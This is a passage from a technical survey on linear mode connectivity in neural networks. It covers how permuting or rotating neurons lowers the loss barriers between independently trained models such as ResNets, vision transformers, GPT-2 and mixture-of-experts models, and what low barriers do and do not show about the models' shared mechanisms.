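With one hidden layer, this is again an ordinary assignment problem. With more, the permutation of each hidden layer reorders the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. If $P_\ell$ permutes hidden layer $\ell$, then $W_\ell^B$ becomes $P_\ell W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^\top$, so the best $P_\ell$ depends on the permutations of the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, so no efficient exact method is likely to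 exist.

Their approximate method is coordinate descent, which improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with every $P_\ell$ equal to the identity.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the permutations of all the others fixed.
3. Score each pair of neurons in that layer by the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The table of scores is $W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1} (W_\ell^B)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^B$.
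4. Solve the assignment problem for this table and update $P_\ell$.
5. Go through the layers in random order until no permutation changes.

Every change increases the dot product, and the number of permutations is finite, so the procedure must stop, though it may not find the best combination. On a single GPU, it took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50. When the researchers scrambled a network with a known random permutation, the procedure recovered that permutation exactly in three or four passes.

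**Learning the permutation.** The third method directly minimizes the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The other two methods don't use the loss between the networks, although their goal is to make it low. A permutation can't change by a small amount, so the method can't apply gradient descent to it and adjusts an auxiliary weight vector $\tilde\theta$ instead. At each step, it uses weight matching to find the reordered copy of B closest to $\tilde\theta$, computes the loss of the average of that copy and A, and takes the gradient with respect to the copy's weights. It then applies this gradient to $\tilde\theta$ as if there had been no reordering step. This is called a straight-through estimator. The search starts from $\tilde\theta = \theta_A$, so its first permutation is the one that weight matching finds.

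### How far reordering lowers the barrier

All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST, though activation matching did slightly worse than the others. The average of two matched networks had lower test loss than either of them. Learning the permutation gave the lowest barriers overall, but the improvement was fairly small and took much more computation.

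Ainsworth and colleagues applied weight matching to larger image classifiers, training VGG-16 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at several multiples of their usual width. At normal width a clear barrier remained, but it shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for the widest ResNet20 models. No one had shown this before for independently trained ResNets. These networks used LayerNorm instead of the usual batch normalization, and that choice strongly affected the result.

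On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two standard ResNet50 models by 67%, and the averaged network classified 51.01% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was only about 7% when the researchers limited weight matching to a single pass through the layers, so part of any remaining barrier may come from the search for a matching rather than from the networks themselves. The researchers suspected that wider models would do better. They also listed cases where the method failed outright, such as VGG networks on MNIST and networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

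Averaging matched networks can also combine what they learned from different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one ResNet20 was trained mostly on images from the first 50 classes and the other mostly on images from the last 50. After matching, some averages of their weights had lower loss on the full test set than either network, but not higher accuracy. This would be hard to explain if matching had paired unrelated neurons.

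### Variance collapse and its repair

In deep networks with batch normalization, averaging two networks can ruin performance even when their neurons are well matched. Jordan and colleagues traced this to what they call variance collapse, in which the averaged network's activations vary less and less between inputs through the layers, until the last layers are almost constant and can't distinguish images.

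The effect already appears in the first layer. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the weighted input sums, before the activation function, of two matched neurons. The corresponding neuron in the averaged network has the sum $\tfrac12(X_1 + X_2)$. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

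Identical neurons have $\rho = 1$, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$. For the unmatched $|x|$ networks, the sums are $x$ and $-x$, so $\rho = -1$ and the variance is zero, which is why their midpoint's output does not depend on $x$. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons in trained networks typically have a correlation of about $0.4$, which reduces the variance to $0.7\,\sigma^2$. They could not extend the calculation rigorously to later layers, but if each of ten layers lost 30% of the variance, only about 3% would remain. In their experiments, the variance fell by more than a factor of ten in VGG and ResNet50, and to almost zero by the end of a 35-layer network.

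*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the usual intuition for why matching should work. If some reordering makes $\theta_B$ approximately equal to $\theta_A$, then the networks between them should behave like both. A correlation of $0.4$ does not fit this intuition well. Matching finds the best available partner for each neuron, but the partners still respond quite differently, so a claim about a neuron in one network may not hold for its partner in the other.

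Jordan and colleagues correct the collapse by rescaling and shifting each neuron or channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image) in the averaged network. Their method, REPAIR, sets the mean and standard deviation of its activations to the averages of the values in the two original networks:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t] = (1-t)\,\mathbb{E}[X_1] + t\,\mathbb{E}[X_2], \qquad \mathrm{std}(X_t) = (1-t)\,\mathrm{std}(X_1) + t\,\mathrm{std}(X_2).$$

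About 5,000 training examples are enough to estimate these quantities. Merging the corrections into the weights then gives a network with the original architecture. The table shows the accuracy of the network halfway between two matched networks.

| Networks | Data | Midpoint before REPAIR | Midpoint after REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8× width, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
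| ResNet20, 8× width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | under 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the correction removed nearly all of the barrier. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20.1 percentage points remained for ResNet50 and one of 12.9 points for the double-width version.

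The LayerNorm row may explain why two earlier studies seem to contradict each other. Singh and Jaggi used a stronger matching method, which can pair a neuron with a weighted combination of several others, and still found a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNets on CIFAR-10. Ainsworth and colleagues used simpler methods and found no barrier. Normalization probably accounts for the difference. LayerNorm recomputes its statistics for every input, so a loss of variance in one layer does not carry over fully to the next. Batch normalization uses statistics recorded during training, which are wrong for the averaged network. For their ImageNet result, Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated these statistics after averaging, which has much of the same effect as REPAIR.

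Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected results are limited as evidence for the conjecture, because it concerns the straight line between $\theta_A$ and a reordered $\theta_B$, and a rescaled average does not lie on that line. At practical widths and without LayerNorm, the line still had a substantial barrier. The correction shows that wrong scales cause most of the damage from averaging, that a few numbers per neuron can fix them, and that most of the information needed to classify the images is still present.

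### Transformers

The symmetries of transformers include rotations and other changes of basis as well as reorderings, so two models may agree closely even though every coordinate of their residual streams differs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended matching to these symmetries, with a different way of matching each part of the model.

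- The neurons of each MLP layer are reordered by weight matching, as in *Git Re-Basin*.
- For attention heads, the method compares the products of the query and key matrices and of the value and output matrices, which do not depend on the basis inside the head. It then pairs up the heads by solving an assignment problem.
- For the residual stream, it looks for a single orthogonal matrix $O$ that brings the weights reading from and writing to the stream as close together as possible. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ collect these weights for the two models, the problem is to minimize $\lVert R_A - R_B O \rVert^2$. The solution has a closed form in terms of the singular value decomposition of $R_B^\top R_A$.

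The best rotation $O$ depends on the permutations, and the best permutations depend on $O$, so the method alternates between updating each. Learned matching, a version that takes more compute, starts from this result and adjusts the permutations and $O$ by gradient descent to lower the loss of averages of the two networks near the midpoint. Models with LayerNorm must first be converted to RMSNorm, as in SliceGPT.

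Theus and colleagues tested vision transformers with six layers, eight heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream. These models process an image as a sequence of small patches. They also trained two small GPT-2 language models with six layers and 512 dimensions from scratch on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Matching method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
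|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of rotation. Reordering the residual stream's coordinates leaves a barrier in all three cases. Allowing a general rotation removes the barrier for the vision transformers and reduces it by about three quarters for GPT-2. For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77 relative to the level set by the two endpoints, and a barrier of 0.41 multiplies it by about 1.5. The language models are therefore much better connected than they first appeared, but averaging two of them still gives a model clearly worse than either.

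Gradient descent hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found. It mainly adjusted the rotation slightly, turning most directions by less than 45 degrees. When learned matching started from the weight matching solution, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared within one or two epochs, but without that starting point a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

Learned matching uses the training labels to choose rotations that make the averaged models perform well. The search is flexible, since a rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters. However, a rotation cannot change what either original model computes, and the zero barriers hold on test images that the search did not use. The result shows that each pair of vision transformers has equivalent copies joined by a straight path of low loss, but not that one could recognize these copies from the weights alone.

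Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" permutations, which match one neuron to a weighted mixture of several. These often improved the averaged model, but they are not parameter symmetries because they generally change the function of the network being matched. A low barrier found this way therefore does not apply to the original two networks.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP layer with several smaller networks, the experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. For an input $x$, the gate gives expert $i$ the score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and a softmax converts the scores into proportions. Every expert contributes in the dense version, while the sparse version saves computation by using only the $k$ experts with the highest scores.

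The layer has two symmetries besides those inside each expert. One can reorder the experts, keeping each with its gate weights, or add the same vector to every $w_i$ and the same number to every $b_i$, because a shift shared by all the scores does not change the softmax. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that the gate has no other symmetries in the dense version, apart from exceptional weights. They proved a similar result under stronger conditions for the sparse version with $k$ greater than one.

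Matching only has to deal with the reordering. If we shift all of network B's gate weights by $c$, then at mixing weight $t$ the averaged network's gate weights all shift by $tc$. The softmax removes this shift too, so it doesn't change the loss anywhere on the line.

Tran and colleagues match the networks in two stages. They first pair up the experts by comparing either the gate weights, after subtracting their mean, or the experts' internal weights. Neurons inside an expert may be in any order, so the comparison of internal weights uses products such as $A^\top A$, where $A$ holds the incoming weights. Reordering the neurons replaces $A$ by $PA$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, and this leaves the product unchanged because $(PA)^\top(PA) = A^\top A$. They then match the neurons within each pair of experts by weight matching.

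The experiments used vision transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 models on WikiText103 and One Billion Word, with up to 16 experts. They covered dense layers, sparse layers with two active experts, and a variant with an additional expert that is always active. After matching, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the two networks in all these settings. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with vision transformers of two, four and six layers, matching reduced the barriers to between about 4% and 11% of their size without it, if the published ratios are percentages.

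Pairing the experts correctly was essential. Tran and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of four experts in 12-layer vision transformers, matching the neurons inside the experts each time. A poor order could leave a barrier almost as high as with no matching at all. The orders chosen by their two methods ranked between second and fifth on average and gave barriers very close to the lowest.

Tran and colleagues compared models that were less independent than those in the other studies. They took a pretrained transformer, replaced the MLP in one layer or in every layer with a randomly initialized mixture of experts, and trained only the new parts with different seeds. All other weights, including the attention heads and the embeddings, were the same in both models, so the two residual streams shared a basis from the start and aligning them required no rotation.

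## Whether permutation explains all the barriers

If neuron order were the only thing separating trained networks, one could reorder the neurons in each network so that all the networks lay in a single basin, a region where loss stays low along the straight line between any two of them. The matching experiments support a narrower claim, because they mostly joined networks two at a time and worked best on networks many times wider than usual.

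### One permutation per pair or one per network

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes two versions of the conjecture. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of trained networks, and let $P[B]$ be network $B$ with its neurons reordered by $P$.

- Weak connectivity holds if every pair $A$, $B$ in $\mathcal{F}$ has some permutation $Q(A, B)$ such that $A$ and $Q(A,B)[B]$ are linearly mode connected.
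- Strong connectivity holds if every network $A$ in $\mathcal{F}$ has a single permutation $Q(A)$ such that $Q(A)[A]$ and $Q(B)[B]$ are linearly mode connected for every pair.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, because reordering two networks in the same way leaves the barrier between them unchanged. Undoing $Q(A)$ on both networks returns $A$ to its original order and puts $B$ in the order $Q(A)^{-1}Q(B)$.

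The converse can fail, because pairwise matchings may contradict each other. For example, suppose three networks have two-dimensional inputs and two neurons each, and the incoming weights of each network's neurons point in opposite directions: $0°$ and $180°$ in $A$, $60°$ and $240°$ in $B$, $120°$ and $300°$ in $C$. Suppose also that two networks are connected when their matched neurons are at most $60°$ apart. Then $A$ and $B$ match in the order given, and so do $B$ and $C$. But $A$ and $C$ match only if one of them is swapped, since $0°$ is close to $300°$ and not to $120°$. Swapping the neurons of one network changes whether it matches each of the other two, so the number of mismatched pairs is always odd. No choice of orderings therefore matches all three pairs at once, even though each pair can be matched separately.

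This is why only the strong version supports the picture of one basin. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Under weak connectivity, the copy of $B$ that connects to $A$ may lie far from the copy that connects to $C$. Strong connectivity provides one copy of each network with low loss on all the lines between them. (Even then, low loss on the three sides of a triangle does not guarantee low loss inside it, so an average of three networks needs its own test.)

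The paper that introduced the weak–strong distinction tested the strong form by training three networks, matching $A$ and $B$ separately to $C$, and measuring the barrier between the reordered $A$ and $B$. The barrier fell as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became wider, but it stayed much higher than when $A$ was matched directly to $B$. The permutations that connected each network to $C$ therefore did not put $A$ and $B$ in the same basin. The matching methods are approximate, so better permutations may exist, and the result neither establishes strong connectivity nor rules it out.

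The same experiments gave firmer support to an intermediate claim, simultaneous weak connectivity, in which one permutation matches two whole sequences of networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a permutation computed from the fully trained networks also matched their partly trained versions. The error barrier stayed between 3 and 8 percentage points throughout training, compared with about 70 between the trained networks before matching. The permutation also matched copies that split off from the two networks after about the fifth epoch and trained on different data orders.

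The permutation even worked for the pruning procedure described in the previous section. The researchers took the list of weights to keep from one network, reordered it to match the neurons of the other, and used it to prune and retrain that second network, which reached the accuracy of the full network with as few as 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, the list failed at every level of pruning. If the permutation only happened to make averages perform well, there would be no reason to expect it to pick out a useful set of connections.

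### The counterexample and the role of training

Low loss alone does not guarantee that reordering can connect two networks, as the hand-built examples show. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that linear mode connectivity is a property of the training procedure, not the architecture. SGD and related methods must favour solutions that can be connected, but the researchers leave open why.

Scaling symmetry causes the barrier between the original $|x|$ network and the rescaled one from the section on curved paths, which has incoming weights $(10, -10)$ and outgoing weights $(0.1, 0.1)$. The average of the two networks computes $3.025\,|x|$ instead of $|x|$. Swapping the rescaled network's neurons first does not help, because the average then computes $4.5 \times 0.55\,|x| = 2.475\,|x|$. Training with weight decay can remove this cause, because weight decay favours the original network, whose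 squared weights sum to $4$, over the rescaled one, whose squared weights sum to about $200$.

Connectivity also seems to develop during training. In small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found that it was hard to achieve near initialization and emerged gradually. Part of the difficulty may be in finding the right permutation. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports that weight matching on partly trained VGG-16 networks failed before about epoch 80, although the permutation from the end of training worked on the same networks. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights did not affect it, but deleting weights at random made it worse.

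### Barriers in networks of ordinary width

Matching leaves a large barrier between many networks of normal size. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, measured the loss halfway between pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Matching reduced the barrier from 3.29 to 2.04. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the averaged network was still close to useless. In ResNets eight times as wide, matching reduced the barrier from 2.64 to 0.51. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, report that barriers between ResNet-20s of standard width, and between ones twice as wide, remain large after matching.

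These leftover barriers have several possible causes. The search may have missed a good permutation, or none may exist. Other symmetries, such as rescaling, may also separate the networks, and the two networks may have learned different things. We can't tell which cause is responsible from the size of the barrier.

Width is usually said to help because a wider network has more permutations to choose from, so one of them is more likely to work. If so, widening should help little unless one also searches for that permutation.

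### Averaging wide networks without matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that widening networks can make permutation unnecessary. They trained pairs of networks independently and averaged the weights without reordering any neurons. Accuracy at the midpoint rose steadily with width and approached that of the original networks. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, for the widest networks.

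| Network and data | Width | Drop without matching | Drop with weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results with matching varied a lot between pairs (the standard deviation for VGG-11 was 3.7 points), so the table does not establish that matching does harm, but it also provides no evidence that these networks need matching. Applying a random permutation before averaging also left accuracy high.

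A wider $|x|$ network shows how this can happen. Suppose there are four hidden neurons, and one training run uses the first two while the other uses the last two:

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $\lvert x\rvert$ |
| Network B | $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $\lvert x\rvert$ |
| Average | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12\lvert x\rvert$ |

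The averaged network contains both originals side by side. Each contributes $\tfrac14|x|$, because averaging halves both its incoming and outgoing weights. The output is therefore $\tfrac12|x|$, and doubling it gives $|x|$.

Ito and colleagues call the general pattern layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. If $f_\ell(x; \theta)$ is the output of layer $\ell$, it requires

$$f_\ell\big(x;\, \lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) = \lambda^\ell f_\ell(x; \theta_A) + (1-\lambda)^\ell f_\ell(x; \theta_B)$$

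at every layer. The last layer of the averaged network then outputs a weighted sum of the two networks' logits, so it makes the same predictions as an ensemble, which runs both networks and combines their outputs.

Two conditions are sufficient for networks without biases. One is that ReLU acts on a mixture of the two networks' inputs as if it were linear, which happens exactly when no neuron receives inputs of opposite sign in the two networks. The other is that each network's weights send the other network's activations to zero. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the activations entering a layer, and suppose the layers before it have already produced $\tfrac12(z_A + z_B)$. The averaged weights then give

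$$\tfrac12(W_A + W_B)\,\tfrac12(z_A + z_B) = \tfrac14\big(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A\big).$$

The second condition makes the last two terms vanish, and each network continues its own computation undisturbed except for the smaller scale.

In wide networks trained with strong weight decay, most neurons receive inputs close to zero, and the few active ones in one network rarely coincide with those in the other. If each network used 10 of 1,000 neurons at random, for example, they would share 0.1 neurons on average. Ito and colleagues found that this overlap shrinks with width and that the unwanted terms shrink relative to the others. The averaged network's logits also came to point in almost the same direction as the sum of the two networks' logits. Their evidence that ReLU acts almost linearly is less striking than it looks, because the measure they used is high even for random inputs.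 They took the cosine similarity between the ReLU of a sum and the sum of the ReLUs, which is $1$ when the two point in the same direction. They calculate that it is about $0.93$ for two random Gaussian vectors of high dimension, though it was higher for the widest networks.

The finding has two limits. First, the logits get smaller towards the midpoint, which makes the predictions underconfident and raises the loss. The loss barrier therefore approaches zero only after rescaling the logits by a fitted constant, although accuracy does not need this correction. Second, the finding depends on how the networks are trained. When the researchers reduced the weight decay coefficient from $0.003$ to $0.0001$, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and neither condition held.

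A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore not in itself evidence that their neurons correspond. In the four-neuron example, averaging the networks works even though every active neuron in one is paired with an idle neuron in the other. If almost any ordering of the neurons works, strong connectivity also holds trivially, for a reason that has little to do with permutation. The falling barriers in the three-network test might be partly due to this effect of width, although weight decay may have been too weak in that test for the effect to occur.

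Permutation still explains a great deal at intermediate widths, where unmatched networks have high barriers and matching removes most of them. But some very wide networks have low barriers even without matching, and nobody has shown that matching alone is enough to remove the barriers between ordinary networks.

### A small gain near the ends of the path

Kiss and colleagues looked for the best point on a matched path instead of the worst, and found that test accuracy rises slightly just after the path leaves either network. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and matched them in 50 pairs. They then used the training data to choose a fixed position near the ends, and compared the test accuracy there with that of the nearer network. At 16 times the standard width, the position was a tenth of the way along the path. The table gives the average change in percentage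 points.

| Width | Towards the matched network | Towards the unmatched network | In a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.009 |
| 8× | +0.118 | −0.041 | −0.012 |
| 16× | +0.181 | −0.073 | −0.002 |

The largest gain is about 18 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. It is interesting mainly because the comparisons rule out some simple explanations. Moving the weights in a random direction did not improve accuracy, so the gain does not come from just any small disturbance. The gain also vanished when the researchers reversed the sign of the difference between the matched networks in a random half of the weights, which changes the direction but not the distance. Adding suitable noise to the original network's logits did not reproduce it either.

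The gain was much larger in damaged networks. Deleting 95% of the weights cut average accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and moving towards the matched network then recovered roughly 1.5 points. The direction to a matched network therefore contains useful information that the direction to an unmatched one does not. But moving in that direction does not seem to transfer the matched network's particular answers. Where mixing changed whether an answer was right, the mixed network agreed with the matched network only about as often as with an unrelated third network.

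### Removing the symmetry from the architecture

Another way to test the permutation account is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. If permutation causes the barriers, there should be none between these networks, even without matching their neurons.

Lim and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they fixed a random selection of each neuron's incoming weights at random values and trained only the rest. Each neuron has a different pattern of fixed weights, so moving a trained neuron to another position generally changes the function. In the other, they trained all the weights but replaced the activation function with $\sigma(x) = \eta(Fx) \odot x$, where $\eta$ is a smooth function with values between $0$ and $1$, $F$ is a fixed random matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $F$ mixes the coordinates, $\sigma$ no longer commutes with permutations. Any two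 networks they compared shared the same fixed values. The table shows loss barriers at the midpoint. Only those in the second column were measured after matching.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, matched | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
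| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights lowered the barrier at least as much as matching did in every case, as the permutation account predicts. The results for the new activation function fit that account less well, because the barriers stayed high even though the function provably does not commute with any permutation. To lower the barrier, the fixed weights also had to be much larger than typical trained ones, for example with a standard deviation of $1$ compared with about $0.03$. Even very small fixed weights should remove an exact symmetry, so something besides exact symmetry must affect the barriers.

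### Symmetries that survive on the data

A network only has to behave the same on the inputs it receives. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show that two neurons with different patterns of fixed weights can still be interchangeable on those inputs, exactly or approximately. They call neurons identifiable if independent training runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons.

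To measure how interchangeable neurons are, they define the realization cost of a function $h$ for neuron $i$ as the smallest norm of trainable weights with which the neuron computes $h$ on the data:

$$\lVert h \rVert_i = \inf\big\{\lVert w \rVert : h_i(w; x) = h(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ in the data}\big\}.$$

Here $h_i(w; x)$ is the neuron's output with trainable weights $w$. The cost is infinite if the neuron cannot compute $h$. Training tends to favour small weights, especially with weight decay, so different runs should settle on the same assignment if swapping two neurons' roles greatly increases the total cost.

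Their two-neuron example has four inputs that depend on only two numbers, $s$ and $t$:

$$x = (s,\; \varepsilon s,\; t,\; \varepsilon t), \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le 1.$$

Neuron 1 can use only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. The remaining weights are fixed at zero. Their weighted sums are therefore

$$w_1 s + w_4\,\varepsilon t \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\,\varepsilon s + w_3 t.$$

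Suppose the layer has to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. If neuron 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, each needs one weight of $1$, and the squared weights sum to $2$. If they swap, each needs a weight of $1/\varepsilon$, and the sum is $2/\varepsilon^2$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Cost of the first assignment | Cost after exchanging roles |
|---|---|---|
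| $1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $0.1$ | 2 | 200 |
| $0$ | 2 | impossible |

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs are $(s, s, t, t)$, so each neuron receives a full copy of both numbers. The architecture treats the neurons differently, but this has no effect on these inputs, so either neuron may take either role in a given run. The two assignments would give different outputs on an input such as $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which never occurs. For small $\varepsilon$, the same architecture effectively determines which neuron takes which role.

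Many coordinates of real inputs are usually correlated, such as neighbouring pixels in an image, so blocking a few of them may leave neurons nearly interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues found that fixing weights at zero left high barriers between fully connected networks on MNIST, and that matching lowered these barriers about as well as in standard networks. When they fixed weights at large random values instead, the barrier before matching disappeared in these networks and shrank in ResNets. Matching neurons by their activations then barely changed their order.

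The data also matter when the fixed weights are large. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, the fixed parts of many neurons respond to them almost identically, so exchanging those neurons barely changes the network's output. The researchers tested this with 64 neurons on artificial data. Accuracy at the midpoint was 46.4 percentage points lower than at the ends when the data varied in 2 dimensions, and 6.1 points lower when they varied in 32. Each figure comes from just two pairs of networks.

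Besides breaking the permutation symmetry, large fixed weights make a layer's output closer to linear in its trained weights. If the fixed part of a ReLU neuron's input is much larger than the trained part, the fixed part mostly determines when the neuron switches on. While the neuron is on, its output depends linearly on its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks in that layer nearly averages the layer's outputs. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation shrinks as the trained part becomes relatively smaller. Low barriers between such networks may therefore come partly from their shared fixed features, and not just from the loss of permutation symmetry. They also prove that a small trained part limits what the networks can learn. When it is small enough, a two-layer network stays close to one with random, untrained features and cannot approximate certain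 functions well.

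## Whether connected networks work the same way inside

If the loss stays low on the straight line between two networks, averaging their weights gives a network that also has low loss. Whether the two networks work alike depends on what "alike" means. They may have equal loss on a dataset, compute the same function on every input, or share a mechanism, meaning that they reach their outputs by the same intermediate steps. Networks with equal loss can compute different functions, and networks that compute the same function can use different mechanisms.

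### Equal loss, equal function and equal mechanism

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on exclusive-or, the task of telling whether two inputs of $1$ or $-1$ have different signs. Of 1,000 random starts, 296 reached a loss below $10^{-12}$, and their solutions fell into two families. In simplified form, a network from each family computes

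$$f_1(x) = \frac{|x_2 - x_1| - 1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2(x) = \frac{1 - |x_1 + x_2|}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where a positive output means "different". On all four training inputs the two outputs agree exactly, so the loss is equal. At $(0, 0)$, which is not in the data, $f_1$ is $-0.71$ and $f_2$ is $0.71$, so the networks give opposite answers.

For equal function without equal mechanism, compare two ways to compute the absolute value:

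$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - 1.$$

The first is the $|x|$ network of the earlier sections. In the second, the last three terms add up to $-x$, so the network doubles the positive part of the input and then subtracts the input. The two networks give the same output for every input, but deleting the same neuron from both can make their outputs differ. Without the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the first network outputs $0$ for $x = 3$ and the second outputs $-3$.

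Training can also produce different procedures for one task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle, at angle $wa$ or $wb$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. One procedure multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos w(a + b).$$

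The other averages the two points. The first coordinate of their midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\frac{w(a - b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a + b)}{2},$$

so the midpoint's direction depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference $a - b$. The signal is weak when the two points are nearly opposite. Small changes to the architecture settings or the initial weights could determine which procedure a network learned from the same training set.

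### Fine-tuned language models that generalize differently

Two studies from 2022 tested whether barriers reveal differences in what networks have learned. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. For the two main tasks, the runs differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classification layer. One hundred models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and another hundred to judge whether two questions are duplicates (QQP).

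The researchers then used diagnostic sentences on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that only checks for shared words, for example, will wrongly conclude that "the cat scared the dog" follows from "the dog scared the cat".

To compare two models, they measured the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them. The gap can exceed the ordinary barrier. If the loss dips, climbs back to the level of the ends and dips again, the ordinary barrier is zero, but the stretch between the two dips has a positive barrier. They computed the gap from the loss on ordinary validation data and grouped the models by it, which gave two clusters on each task.

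| Task and test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, shared-word diagnostic | accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled-word diagnostic | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

On MNLI, the models in the two clusters are almost equally accurate on ordinary data but behave very differently on the diagnostic set. The larger cluster did better on the shared-word test, but still worse than a coin toss would, so it is "generalizing" only relative to the smaller cluster. On a diagnostic about grammatical phrases, the smaller cluster tended to do better. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the 12 models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the others use shortcuts that depend on syntax.

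The QQP evidence is weaker because the clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic, and ordinary validation scores separate them more clearly. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps.

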